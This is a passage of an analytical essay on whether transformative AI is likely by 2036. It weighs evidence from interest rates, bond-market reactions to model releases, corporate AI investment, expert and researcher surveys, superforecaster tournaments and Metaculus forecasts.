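We also can't compare the current rate with what it would be if there were no chance of transformative AI, because nobody knows that rate accurately enough. The model puts it at 2.8%, but the actual rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. This error is larger than the whole effect of a ten percent chance of transformative AI.

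The 30-year real rate has risen a good deal since then. Kotok (2026), in *The Scott Bessent Trade*, put it at 3.02% on 20 August, the highest in about 25 years, and at about 2.95% on 24 September. The 10-year rate was 2.91% on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026), so the 30-year rate is probably still close to 3%.

That is about 1.4 points higher than at the end of 2022. If the prospect of transformative AI caused the whole rise, and investors had given it no chance before, the model implies about a 15% chance by 2036. If it caused none of the rise, the chance could still be close to zero.

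Commentators have offered other explanations. The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) mentions worries about inflation and heavy corporate borrowing, and Phillips (2026), in *Why Treasury yields are ripping higher*, adds strong economic data. Inflation can't be the main cause of this year's rise, because Chinn (2026), in *Is It Real?*, shows that most of the increase in 10-year yields has been in real rates. Baker (2026), in *Interest Rate on 30-Year Bonds Hit 20-Year High*, points to government deficits, the cost of the war with Iran and companies' enormous borrowing to build data centres. So AI may be raising interest rates because AI companies need so much capital, even if no lender expects explosive growth.

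Interest rates are better evidence against high probabilities. In the 2022 model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 would have added 6.5 percentage points to interest rates, and it is hard to see what could have hidden such a large effect. Halperin takes a similar view in a March interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026). He thinks rates rule out a confident expectation of 30% growth any time soon, but says that even an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect from them.

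### Whether to trust investors

Chow and colleagues think forecasters should give investors' views a lot of weight. According to the efficient market hypothesis, prices reflect all public information, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by trading on it. If interest rates ought to be three percentage points higher, US government bonds are overpriced by about $2 trillion, or $1 trillion if only rates beyond ten years are too low. It would be strange for professional investors to ignore a mispricing that large.

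Chow and colleagues give two examples of investors working out something that the public didn't know. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, share prices suggest that investors identified the company responsible before any official finding. In 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461% after the announcement of the first hydrogen bomb tests, although the use of lithium was secret. In both cases somebody already knew the answer, but nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive. Chow and colleagues say that how well markets forecast over longer periods still needs to be tested.

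Chow and colleagues argue that investors can profit before AI arrives by betting against long-term bonds now and taking their profit when other investors change their minds. They are replying to the objection that investors can't profit from being right, because nobody collects if everyone dies and the winnings hardly matter if everyone becomes rich. The bet would fail only if AI arrived so suddenly that prices had no time to adjust. People who expect extinction can also borrow money today and spend it.

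The reply works for someone who expects other investors to change their minds within a few years. A longer wait is risky, because interest rates could fall in the meantime and force the investor to give up the bet at a loss. People who expect transformative AI soon may also have too little money to move a market worth many trillions of dollars. Nor would a profit prove them right, because anyone who bet against long-term inflation-linked bonds at the end of 2022 has probably made money, whether or not AI contributed to the rise in rates.

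Even if we defer to investors completely, bond prices imply only a range of probabilities, which includes both 5% and 15%.

### Unequal gains and saving as a precaution

The argument also assumes that most people will share in the growth. If only a few people in Silicon Valley expect to become rich, everyone else still has a reason to save. Chow and colleagues answer that wealthy investors have the most influence on prices, so a rich minority would be enough to push rates up. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting most people.

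Unequal gains from AI could push interest rates in either direction. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, considers a world in which people who are already wealthy when AI arrives control most of it. Everyone then competes to build up wealth beforehand, which raises one-year interest rates to between 10 and 16%.

A year later, Maresca published a model with the opposite result. In the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% and the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets such as shares. People who hold mainly safe bonds may lose income, so they save more and accept a lower return.

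Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth can take different forms. If growth means more of the same goods, each extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. But if it brings new things worth buying, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, money stays valuable and people have more reason to save.

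Workers who don't know whether AI will make them rich or put them out of work may save more as a precaution, which would hold interest rates down. Chow and colleagues tested a version of this by adding a 20% chance that the economy would stop growing by 2053. With Cotra's probabilities, AI then raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points instead of about three. They tested only one kind of bad outcome.

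### What happens to bond yields when new AI models come out

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) found that yields on US government bonds fell around the release of major AI models. If the prospect of transformative AI raises interest rates, good news about AI should raise them too. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall usually began in the two or three weeks before the release, perhaps because some people had early access.

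Andrews and Farboodi then split the release dates by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier or later around that time. It moved earlier for 17 dates and later for the other 13. Only the first group had a statistically significant fall in yields.

To check whether this could be chance, they compared the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, the overall result held up after they corrected for testing many bonds. Over 30 days, the result for good news held up but the overall result did not. Yields still fell after good news when they controlled for other economic news and when they left out up to three releases at a time.

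The meaning of the fall is much less clear. In the simplest economic model, investors responded to each release by expecting slower growth, or by lowering the annual chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that chance would have fallen by 2.9 points, so investors would have had to start with at least a 2.9% chance each year, or about 26% over ten years. A chance that high doesn't fit well with the low interest rates of 2022. It would also be odd for good news about AI to make extreme outcomes seem less likely.

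Andrews and Farboodi consider several other explanations:

- AI will shift wealth away from the people who hold safe bonds, as in Maresca's second model.
- AI will make rich people richer. They save more of their income, so there will be more money to lend.
- Faster growth will improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. The price of insurance against an American default hardly moved around the releases, which counts against this.

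None of these explains why yields didn't rise after bad news. Perhaps the bad news wasn't very bad. Even around the releases that pushed the Metaculus date later, forecasters on average became slightly more confident that human-level AI would arrive by 2040.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this research. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) introduces an earlier version of it with the single word "No". Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves the price of bonds that have no direct connection with AI. The data fit both readings, since we can't infer from investors' reaction to AI news what probability they started with.

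Almost all the models in the original study were closed, meaning that only the company that made them could run or modify them. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) added models with open weights, which anyone can download, for a total of 24 closed and 23 open. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about the same amount around the open ones, so the two kinds together had roughly no effect.

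Open and closed models use similar technology, so it is hard to believe that one makes transformative AI seem closer and the other further away. Björkegren suggests that investors may care about who will benefit, or may expect open models to lead more companies to borrow and invest. He also warns that the release dates might coincide with other events, and that there is little data so far. Unlike Andrews and Farboodi, he found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. These studies are evidence that investors pay attention to AI, but we can't use them to estimate when it will become transformative.

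### What AI spending implies about growth

Companies' spending suggests much more optimism about AI than interest rates do. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, studied Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their combined capital investment rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and was on course for about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter asked how much more productive AI must have become for this investment to break even.

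They assume AI equipment lasts about four years, so $155 billion a year would maintain a stock worth about $620 billion. By the end of 2027 the companies will have invested about $2.45 trillion in four years. Some of that replaces worn-out equipment, and the rest is enough to make the stock about 2.7 times as large. In their model, the most profitable amount of equipment rises in proportion to productivity, so AI must have become about 2.7 times as productive. Because AI is still a small part of the economy, this adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030.

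Wachter and Wachter estimate much higher long-run growth, about 7% a year, based mainly on share prices. Dividends on large American companies are only about 1% of the share price, so if investors want a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter match this growth by assuming a 4% chance each year that AI becomes another 2.7 times as productive.

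The 7% is probably too high as a forecast for the whole economy, because it applies to the AI sector, and the economy would grow that fast only once AI made up nearly all of it. Dividends also leave out the money companies return to investors by buying back shares. And the calculation assumes that companies and investors are right about AI. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or a race in which each company builds for customers that only one of them can win. Still, their estimate of the productivity gain so far is much larger than the one Acemoglu got by counting tasks.

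Yet in their model, even an economy dominated by AI has a safe interest rate only about half a percentage point higher than an economy without it. Chow and colleagues associate a rise of that size with just a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043. Faster growth would also make government debt easier to repay, which could lower observed yields by another 0.2 to 0.4 points.

The effect is small because the growth is uncertain. Most years bring no jump in productivity, and cautious people save in case the next jump never comes. The half-point figure assumes a risk aversion of 3 on a common measure of how much people dislike risk. With a risk aversion of 1, the rise is about two points.

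This matters even more for the kind of growth Chow and colleagues have in mind. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, a twentyfold jump in consumption, with the same 4% chance each year, adds almost four percentage points to the safe rate at a risk aversion of 1. At a risk aversion of 3, it adds about a hundredth of a point, because people that cautious plan almost entirely for the years without a jump.

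A 4% chance each year comes to about one in three over ten years, so investors this cautious could think explosive growth by 2036 quite likely and still lend at today's rates. The same reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, because investors who died would get no benefit from their bonds, however cautious they had been. Low interest rates are still evidence against a high chance of extinction, but they are much weaker evidence against explosive growth than the Ramsey rule suggests.

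## Surveys of AI researchers and other experts

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed a mixed panel of experts since 2025.

### How AI Impacts turns answers into dates

The 2016 survey went to 1,634 people who had published the year before at NIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that 352 of them (21%) replied. The 2022 survey went to authors at the same two conferences, and the 2023 survey went to about 20,000 authors from six conferences and journals, of whom 2,778 replied.

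Half of the respondents asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) name the years by which they give it a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half give the probability that it arrives within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fit a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers, then average the curves to get a probability of HLMI by each year.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often misses one of a respondent's three answers. Adamczewski found a respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years, where the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when he used curves that pass exactly through everyone's answers, the combined forecast hardly changed.

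The last two columns of this table are estimates, made by linear interpolation between the published dates. The final column excludes the probability each group gave to HLMI arriving by the end of 2026.

| Survey | Respondents | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2036 if not by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 22% | 12% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 19% | 14% |
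| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 29% | 23% |

All three forecasts for HLMI are above ten percent, even after adjusting for the years that have passed without it. The 2023 forecast for the automation of every occupation is slightly below ten percent, which may have more to do with the question than with AI.

The 50% date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years by 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019 in which the 50% date was also 2060, for machines that could do "every or almost every" human task. Some of its respondents had taken part in the 2016 survey, and their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

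The 2023 jump in optimism about AI in general followed the launch of ChatGPT. The wider list of conferences doesn't seem to explain it, because Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors from the new conferences and the original two. But forecasts for specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved only one year earlier on average, and most of the tasks also in the 2016 survey had later dates in 2023.

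AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the 2024 answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

### Years or probabilities

Researchers who give probabilities for fixed years consistently forecast later dates than researchers who give years for fixed probabilities. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts assigned the two formats at random. People answering in probabilities put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while people answering in years put it 17 years away.

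Adamczewski's tables of raw answers let us estimate how the question format affects the probability for 2036. The median respondent who answered in probabilities gave 10% for 2033 and 30% for 2043, which implies about 16% by 2036. Among those who answered in years, the median date was 2028 for a 10% chance and 2043 for a 50% chance, which implies about 31% by 2036. Answering in years nearly doubles the probability, but both figures are above ten percent.

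At least about 15% of individual researchers must have put the chance of HLMI by 2036 below ten percent. Among those who answered in probabilities, about 15% gave it a chance of 4% or less by 2043, so they can't consistently have given it more than that by 2036. Among those who answered in years, about 15% said the chance would not reach 10% until 2043 or later. The share below ten percent for 2036 is probably a good deal larger among those who answered in probabilities, since half of them gave 10% or less for 2033.

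Averaging everyone's probabilities gives these sceptics little influence. If one person says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5%, and if the second person says 0.1% instead, it is still about 5%. The geometric mean of the odds would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't apply that method directly because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly zero or one. He estimates that the ordinary average of this survey is roughly equal to the geometric mean of the odds after raising every answer below 10% to 10% and lowering every answer above 90% to 90%. This seriously limits the average's usefulness for judging whether the probability is below ten percent. The medians don't have this problem, and for HLMI they point to the same side of the threshold as the average.

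Grace and colleagues also estimated the date indirectly, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same average rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, or by about 2042. This is close to the direct forecast for HLMI, although the median doesn't show how long the slowest areas would take.

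Researchers have underestimated AI progress on at least one important question. In Todd's comparison, AI solved a major open problem in mathematics 28 years before the median researcher's date. Their probabilities for 2036 may be too low for the same reason, but one error isn't enough to work out a correction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* is sceptical of the survey's specific numbers and concludes only that, as of 2023, a significant fraction of researchers thought something like AGI was a realistic near-term possibility. The survey can support that conclusion whichever format and average we use.

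### Who answered

Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part, so the result could be wrong if people who expect advanced AI soon were more likely to reply. AI Impacts says in its *FAQ* that it tried to prevent this by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", offering payment and sending many reminders. About 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey.

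AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and those who responded expected HLMI earlier. Correcting for that would make the combined date earlier. Only about 10% of respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines particularly interested them, so at most roughly that share came from the AI safety community.

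None of this rules out a bias unrelated to nationality or declared interests, but that bias would have to be large to bring the average over everyone AI Impacts contacted below ten percent. If the people who replied give HLMI a 29% chance by 2036 on average, the 85% who didn't reply would have to average less than 7%.

### LEAP and its definition of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute chose the members of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) itself and sends them a new set of questions about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, which the institute compares with superforecasters and members of the public.

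Most of the experts on LEAP's panel don't build AI. *Wave 2* (2025) reports responses from 277 of them: 97 researchers at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. A panel like this knows less about machine learning than the conference authors do, but more about how organisations and economies respond to new technology. Because the members stay the same, a change in the results is more likely to mean that they changed their minds.

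The eighth wave ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as an AI system on public sale that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by how well people did them in 2025.
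- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and when this would happen if it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance that it happens before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it happens by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

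### From 2039 back to 2036

Multiplying the experts' two answers gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039 (0.80 × 0.25), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. To get a figure for 2036, we have to assume how that chance rises between spring 2026 and 2039.

| Assumption | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| The probability rises in a straight line to 20% in 2039 | 15% |
| The yearly chance starts at zero and grows steadily | 12% |
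| A lognormal curve (a bell curve with a long right tail) fitted to all three dates | 12% |

Other reasonable curves give between about 11% and 15%.

Multiplying the medians gives only an approximate result, because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose three panelists give AGI a 50%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it, in the same order, a 25%, 5% and 60% chance of arriving by 2039. The medians are 80% and 25%, which multiply to 20%. But the panelists' overall chances of AGI by 2039 are 12.5%, 4% and 57%, with a median of 12.5%.

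An error that large would bring LEAP's figure for 2036 below ten percent. The actual error is probably smaller, because panelists who are confident that AGI will come this century presumably also tend to expect it sooner. If the panelists ranked in the same order on both questions, multiplying the medians would give the right answer.

The median is so close to the threshold that many of LEAP's experts must have given forecasts below ten percent, though probably fewer than half did. At least some of these experts must have thought about the question, since they had been answering detailed surveys about AI for most of a year.

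LEAP's AGI is in some ways a harder milestone than Karnofsky's. An AI that transformed science but was a mediocre diplomat or novelist wouldn't meet the first condition. The panel might also take a few years to agree that AGI had arrived. But the definition leaves out physical work, including laboratory work.

### As important as agriculture

Another question in the same wave is closer to the original definition of transformative AI. Panelists estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-level scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

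On average, the experts gave level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, for a combined 35% chance that AI will be at least as important as agriculture by 2040. This implies about a 27% chance by 2036 if the yearly chance of reaching level 9 is constant, or about 20% if the yearly chance starts at zero and grows steadily.

The experts' probabilities are higher here than for AGI, partly because these figures are averages and the AGI figures are medians. AI could also be this important without being better than most professionals in every office job. But nobody can measure a technology's level on Silver's scale, and panelists may have different ideas of what it would take for a technology to match agriculture's importance after only a few years of use. The figure therefore deserves less trust than the AGI forecast, even though the question is closer to what Karnofsky meant.

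Most of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 hardly changed their minds. The experts' expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### LEAP's record so far

The panel's forecasts about AI capabilities have mostly been too low. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14% on the hard programming problems in LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% just after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out that the set contained only fifteen problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters were too pessimistic about AI's performance on three earlier tests of mathematics, general knowledge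 and reading.

In the spring 2026 wave, the median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon on METR's tasks to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR announced a result of 3.1 hours. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2028. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is between four and ten hours, it exceeds the experts' forecast for 2026 and may already meet their forecast for 2030.

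*LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, by Bazir, reports that LEAP's experts also gave AI a 20% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. One of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved in November 2026 by a proof made with AI. At 20%, this forecast alone isn't a bad miss, but it is another that underestimated AI progress.

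The panel gave its AGI dates before any of this autumn's results came out, including METR's evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier by a year or more in response to those results. LEAP's experts would probably give earlier dates now too, but their forecasts changed little over the previous nine months, which suggests that most wouldn't move nearly as far.

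### When vote shares became probabilities

In LEAP's first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress through 2030, similar to those economists later read in the Chicago Fed study. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* pointed out that the panelists had predicted what percentage of LEAP's members would choose each description in 2030, not how likely each one was.

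The share of a panel expected to call progress rapid can be very different from the probability that progress will be rapid. In an election, a candidate whom everyone expects to get 55% of the vote may be almost certain to win. Similarly, a panelist could be sure that progress will be moderate, expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway, and correctly answer 25%. Someone who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance might expect 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens and 10% to report it even if it doesn't. Their best answer is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%, or 24%.

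For unlikely scenarios, the predicted share of votes will usually be higher than the probability. But some panelists probably misread the question and gave a probability instead, so there is no way to convert the 23% into the probability the experts believed. The institute corrected its report in December 2025 to describe the figure as a share of panelists.

One of the report's authors explained on the forum where the criticism appeared that the institute can check forecasts of the panel's future votes, and so can reward accurate forecasters. That is an advantage over asking people whether progress will be "rapid". The AGI question in the eighth wave keeps this advantage and avoids the confusion, because panelists gave the probability that more than half the panel would agree.

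The critic also objected that even the slow description assumed a lot of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, and that starting from there might push people's answers up. The author replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some panelists thought AI was already at the slow level. Panelists saw only one version of the question, so we can't tell how much the descriptions affected their answers.

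The same post gives an extreme example of how wording can affect estimates of small probabilities. In a 2023 survey by the institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" next to examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. Estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 are probably less sensitive to wording, since few people think it that unlikely, but some answers just under or over ten percent may reflect the answer format more than beliefs about AI.

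### People chosen for their concern about AI

In a February 2026 survey connected with the Summit on Existential Security, people who lead or influence work on AI risk gave far earlier dates than respondents to AI Impacts or LEAP. Of the 59 who agreed to publish their answers, about three quarters gave AGI at least even odds by 2037. When the questions about tasks and occupations in AI Impacts' 2023 survey are combined, only about a quarter of respondents gave at least even odds by 2045.

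Most of the gap probably comes from who took part, though the definitions also differ and more than two years of rapid progress separate the surveys. People who expect AGI in 2080 have little reason to spend their careers preparing for it, so a meeting about AI risk will attract few of them. The respondents also agreed with one another much more than the conference authors did. That might be because they know the subject better, but they also read the same forecasts and talk to the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

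Employees of AI companies are another selected group. Sacher and colleagues found that 91% of Anthropic's staff, but only 39% of American adults, expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. People who expected less of AI were less likely to apply there. But the staff also work with new models before the public can, and a survey can't separate what they have learned from what they believed when they joined.

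## Superforecasters and forecasting platforms

AI Impacts and LEAP mostly asked people who know about AI. Another approach is to ask people who are good at forecasting in general. Superforecasters earned the name by making accurate forecasts, a year or two ahead, of things like foreign elections and the price of gold. In 2022 a group of them gave very low probabilities for advanced AI, while users of the forecasting site Metaculus now give much higher ones.

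### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and other dangers. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at other teams' forecasts. They could change their forecasts at each stage and had to explain their reasons.

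It is hard to reward accuracy when nobody will know the answer for decades. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, explains how the institute handled this in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. For short-run questions, the institute set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. For long-run risks, it also used reciprocal scoring, asking participants to predict what superforecasters and experts would say and rewarding them for getting close.

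The institute had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public. It paid a third of them for matching the outcome and a third for matching superforecasters' predictions, and gave the rest no reward for accuracy. The two rewarded groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the unrewarded group. But those questions resolved quickly. Over thirty years, forecasters who are paid to predict one another could all make the same mistake and still be rewarded.

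Neither group was a random sample. The experts were people willing to spend four months on the project. Three superforecasters told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks. The superforecasters who did take part may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general, and a representative group might have given even lower figures for AI.

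Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after months of argument between superforecasters and experts, neither group had materially moved the other. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35%.

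### What the answers imply for 2036

The institute asked four questions that bear on transformative AI. Two were in the tournament, one was in a later survey, and one was in both. None produced a figure for 2036, so the last two columns of this table are estimates.

| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts | Superforecasters, by 2036 | AI experts, by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 | 9% by 2030, 46% by 2050 | 4–7% | About 20% |
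| "Advanced AI" exists | 5% by 2035, 50% by 2060 | 5% by 2029, 50% by 2046 | 6–7% | 20–24% |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or changes the world as much | 13% by 2070 | 20% by 2070 | 4% | 6% |
| World economy grows more than 15% in a year | 2.75% by 2100 | 25% by 2100 | 0.5% | 5% |

The ranges in the first two rows come from drawing a straight line between the published figures and assuming the yearly chance rises steadily. The last two rows assume a constant hazard.

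All the superforecasters' estimates are below ten percent, including the one for advanced AI, which is an easier milestone than Karnofsky's. It requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to expose the machine
- answer questions well across many fields
- solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews
- learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours of play or less

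An AI could meet the superforecasters' milestone and still be a poor scientist, so a demanding milestone can't explain their low figures. It can explain the low forecasts from economists, which are about growth, and the low forecast from AI researchers, which is about automating every occupation. As of October 2022, the superforecasts are the clearest case of a respected method that put transformative AI by 2036 below ten percent.

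The exact numbers are less reliable than the direction. Only about thirty superforecasters answered each of the two AGI questions, and only five AI experts answered the one about Bostrom. The 25% for fast growth also came from five experts, and when the institute asked 23 experts the same question after the tournament, their median was 5%. The superforecasters' answers were also inconsistent. In the later survey, they gave growth above 15% a 3.75% chance by 2070 but only a 3% chance by 2100, even though growth that fast by 2070 would also count toward the 2100 deadline.

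The forecasters who expected a long wait relied heavily on history, because people had been predicting human-level AI for about 75 years and had usually been too optimistic. Some thought that the last 5% of the problem would be much harder than the first 95%, as it had been with driverless cars, or that AI would run out of training data because most human behaviour has never been recorded. At least some of these forecasters knew something of the case for earlier dates, since one team copied out the figures from Karnofsky's 2021 table and called them "very thoughtful numbers".

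### How the first forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares each group's probabilities with what happened in AI.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
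| AI's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, for example, cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. The superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate about hydrogen and less accurate about AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

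If we had trusted the two groups equally about AI before the Olympiad, we should now give the experts about 79% of the weight and the superforecasters 21%, because the experts had given the gold medal 3.7 times as high a probability. Applied to the Bostrom question, these weights give about 17% by 2036, up from about 13% with equal weights. Multiplying in the other three AI results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but we shouldn't do this because all four results depended on how quickly the same kind of AI improved.

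This calculation assumes that people who predict test scores accurately are more likely to be right about AGI, and the evidence for that is poor. In the tournament, short-run accuracy had no clear relationship with people's forecasts of long-run catastrophe, though those depend on much besides when AGI arrives. Epoch AI found a similar result for forecasts of timing. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted AI's progress in 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

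A result that counts more against the superforecasters is that individual participants, on average, did no better than a simple formula that extended the current trend. The formula had an advantage because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. Still, forecasters often defend a low probability of AGI as the outside view, and in this tournament the simplest outside view was at least as accurate as the participants' judgement. Extending the trend in AI's time horizons gives much earlier dates than the superforecasters did.

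Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI has arrived, while AI experts gave 9%. The superforecasters could easily turn out to be right, because the question depends on one person's statement. If Bostrom hasn't said so by then, we will have learned almost nothing about which group forecasts better, since both gave that outcome at least a 91% chance. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one. The 1% figure reflects what a group of careful people believed a month before ChatGPT launched. It's a poor guide to 2036, because they were forecasting from a rate of progress that AI has since exceeded.

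### What Metaculus users are forecasting

Anyone can make a forecast on Metaculus. The site combines each user's latest prediction into a single distribution, giving more weight to those made more recently, and scores each user when a question resolves. About 1,900 forecasters have answered its main AGI question.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* sets peculiar conditions. A system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that can include images and audio, and be able to control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car from written instructions. It must also score highly on MMLU and on a programming test called APPS.

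This question could resolve too early or too late for our purposes. One successful demonstration is enough for the Turing test, and Longterm Wiki cautions that a system could meet every condition and still lack the independence to replace human workers. It could also resolve late, because an AI that had transformed science might not count for years if nobody tested it on the model car task. The robotics condition at least makes the question harder than most tests of purely mental ability.

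The forecast has changed a lot since 2020, when the median was fifty years away, according to 80,000 Hours. The latest figures here are from Metaculus, from around mid-2026.

| Date of forecast | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | About 2070 | – |
| October 2022 | – | 2040 | – |
| February 2026 | 2029 | 2033 | – |
| Mid-2026 | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |

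Metaculus users therefore gave this kind of AGI about a 75% chance of arriving by 2036. Someone who accepts that figure but puts transformative AI below ten percent must believe that such a system would have less than about a 13% chance of leading to the automation of science by the deadline.

Another question on the site makes that position harder to hold. Users expected a "weakly general" AI, which has easier conditions to meet, by September 2027, with a 75% chance by November 2029. They expected the first superintelligent AI 28 months after that, with a 75% chance that it follows within 117 months. If the delay doesn't depend on when the first system arrives, these answers imply a little over a 50% chance of superintelligence by the end of 2036, and superintelligence would surely be enough to automate research. However, only 357 people forecast the delay, compared with 1,800 for weakly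 general AI.

The median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, which is more than twice today's rate but far short of the 30% that would count as explosive growth. Three quarters of the distribution was below 11.6%. This is weak evidence because there were only 35 forecasters, but economists also expect AI's abilities to advance much faster than the economy.

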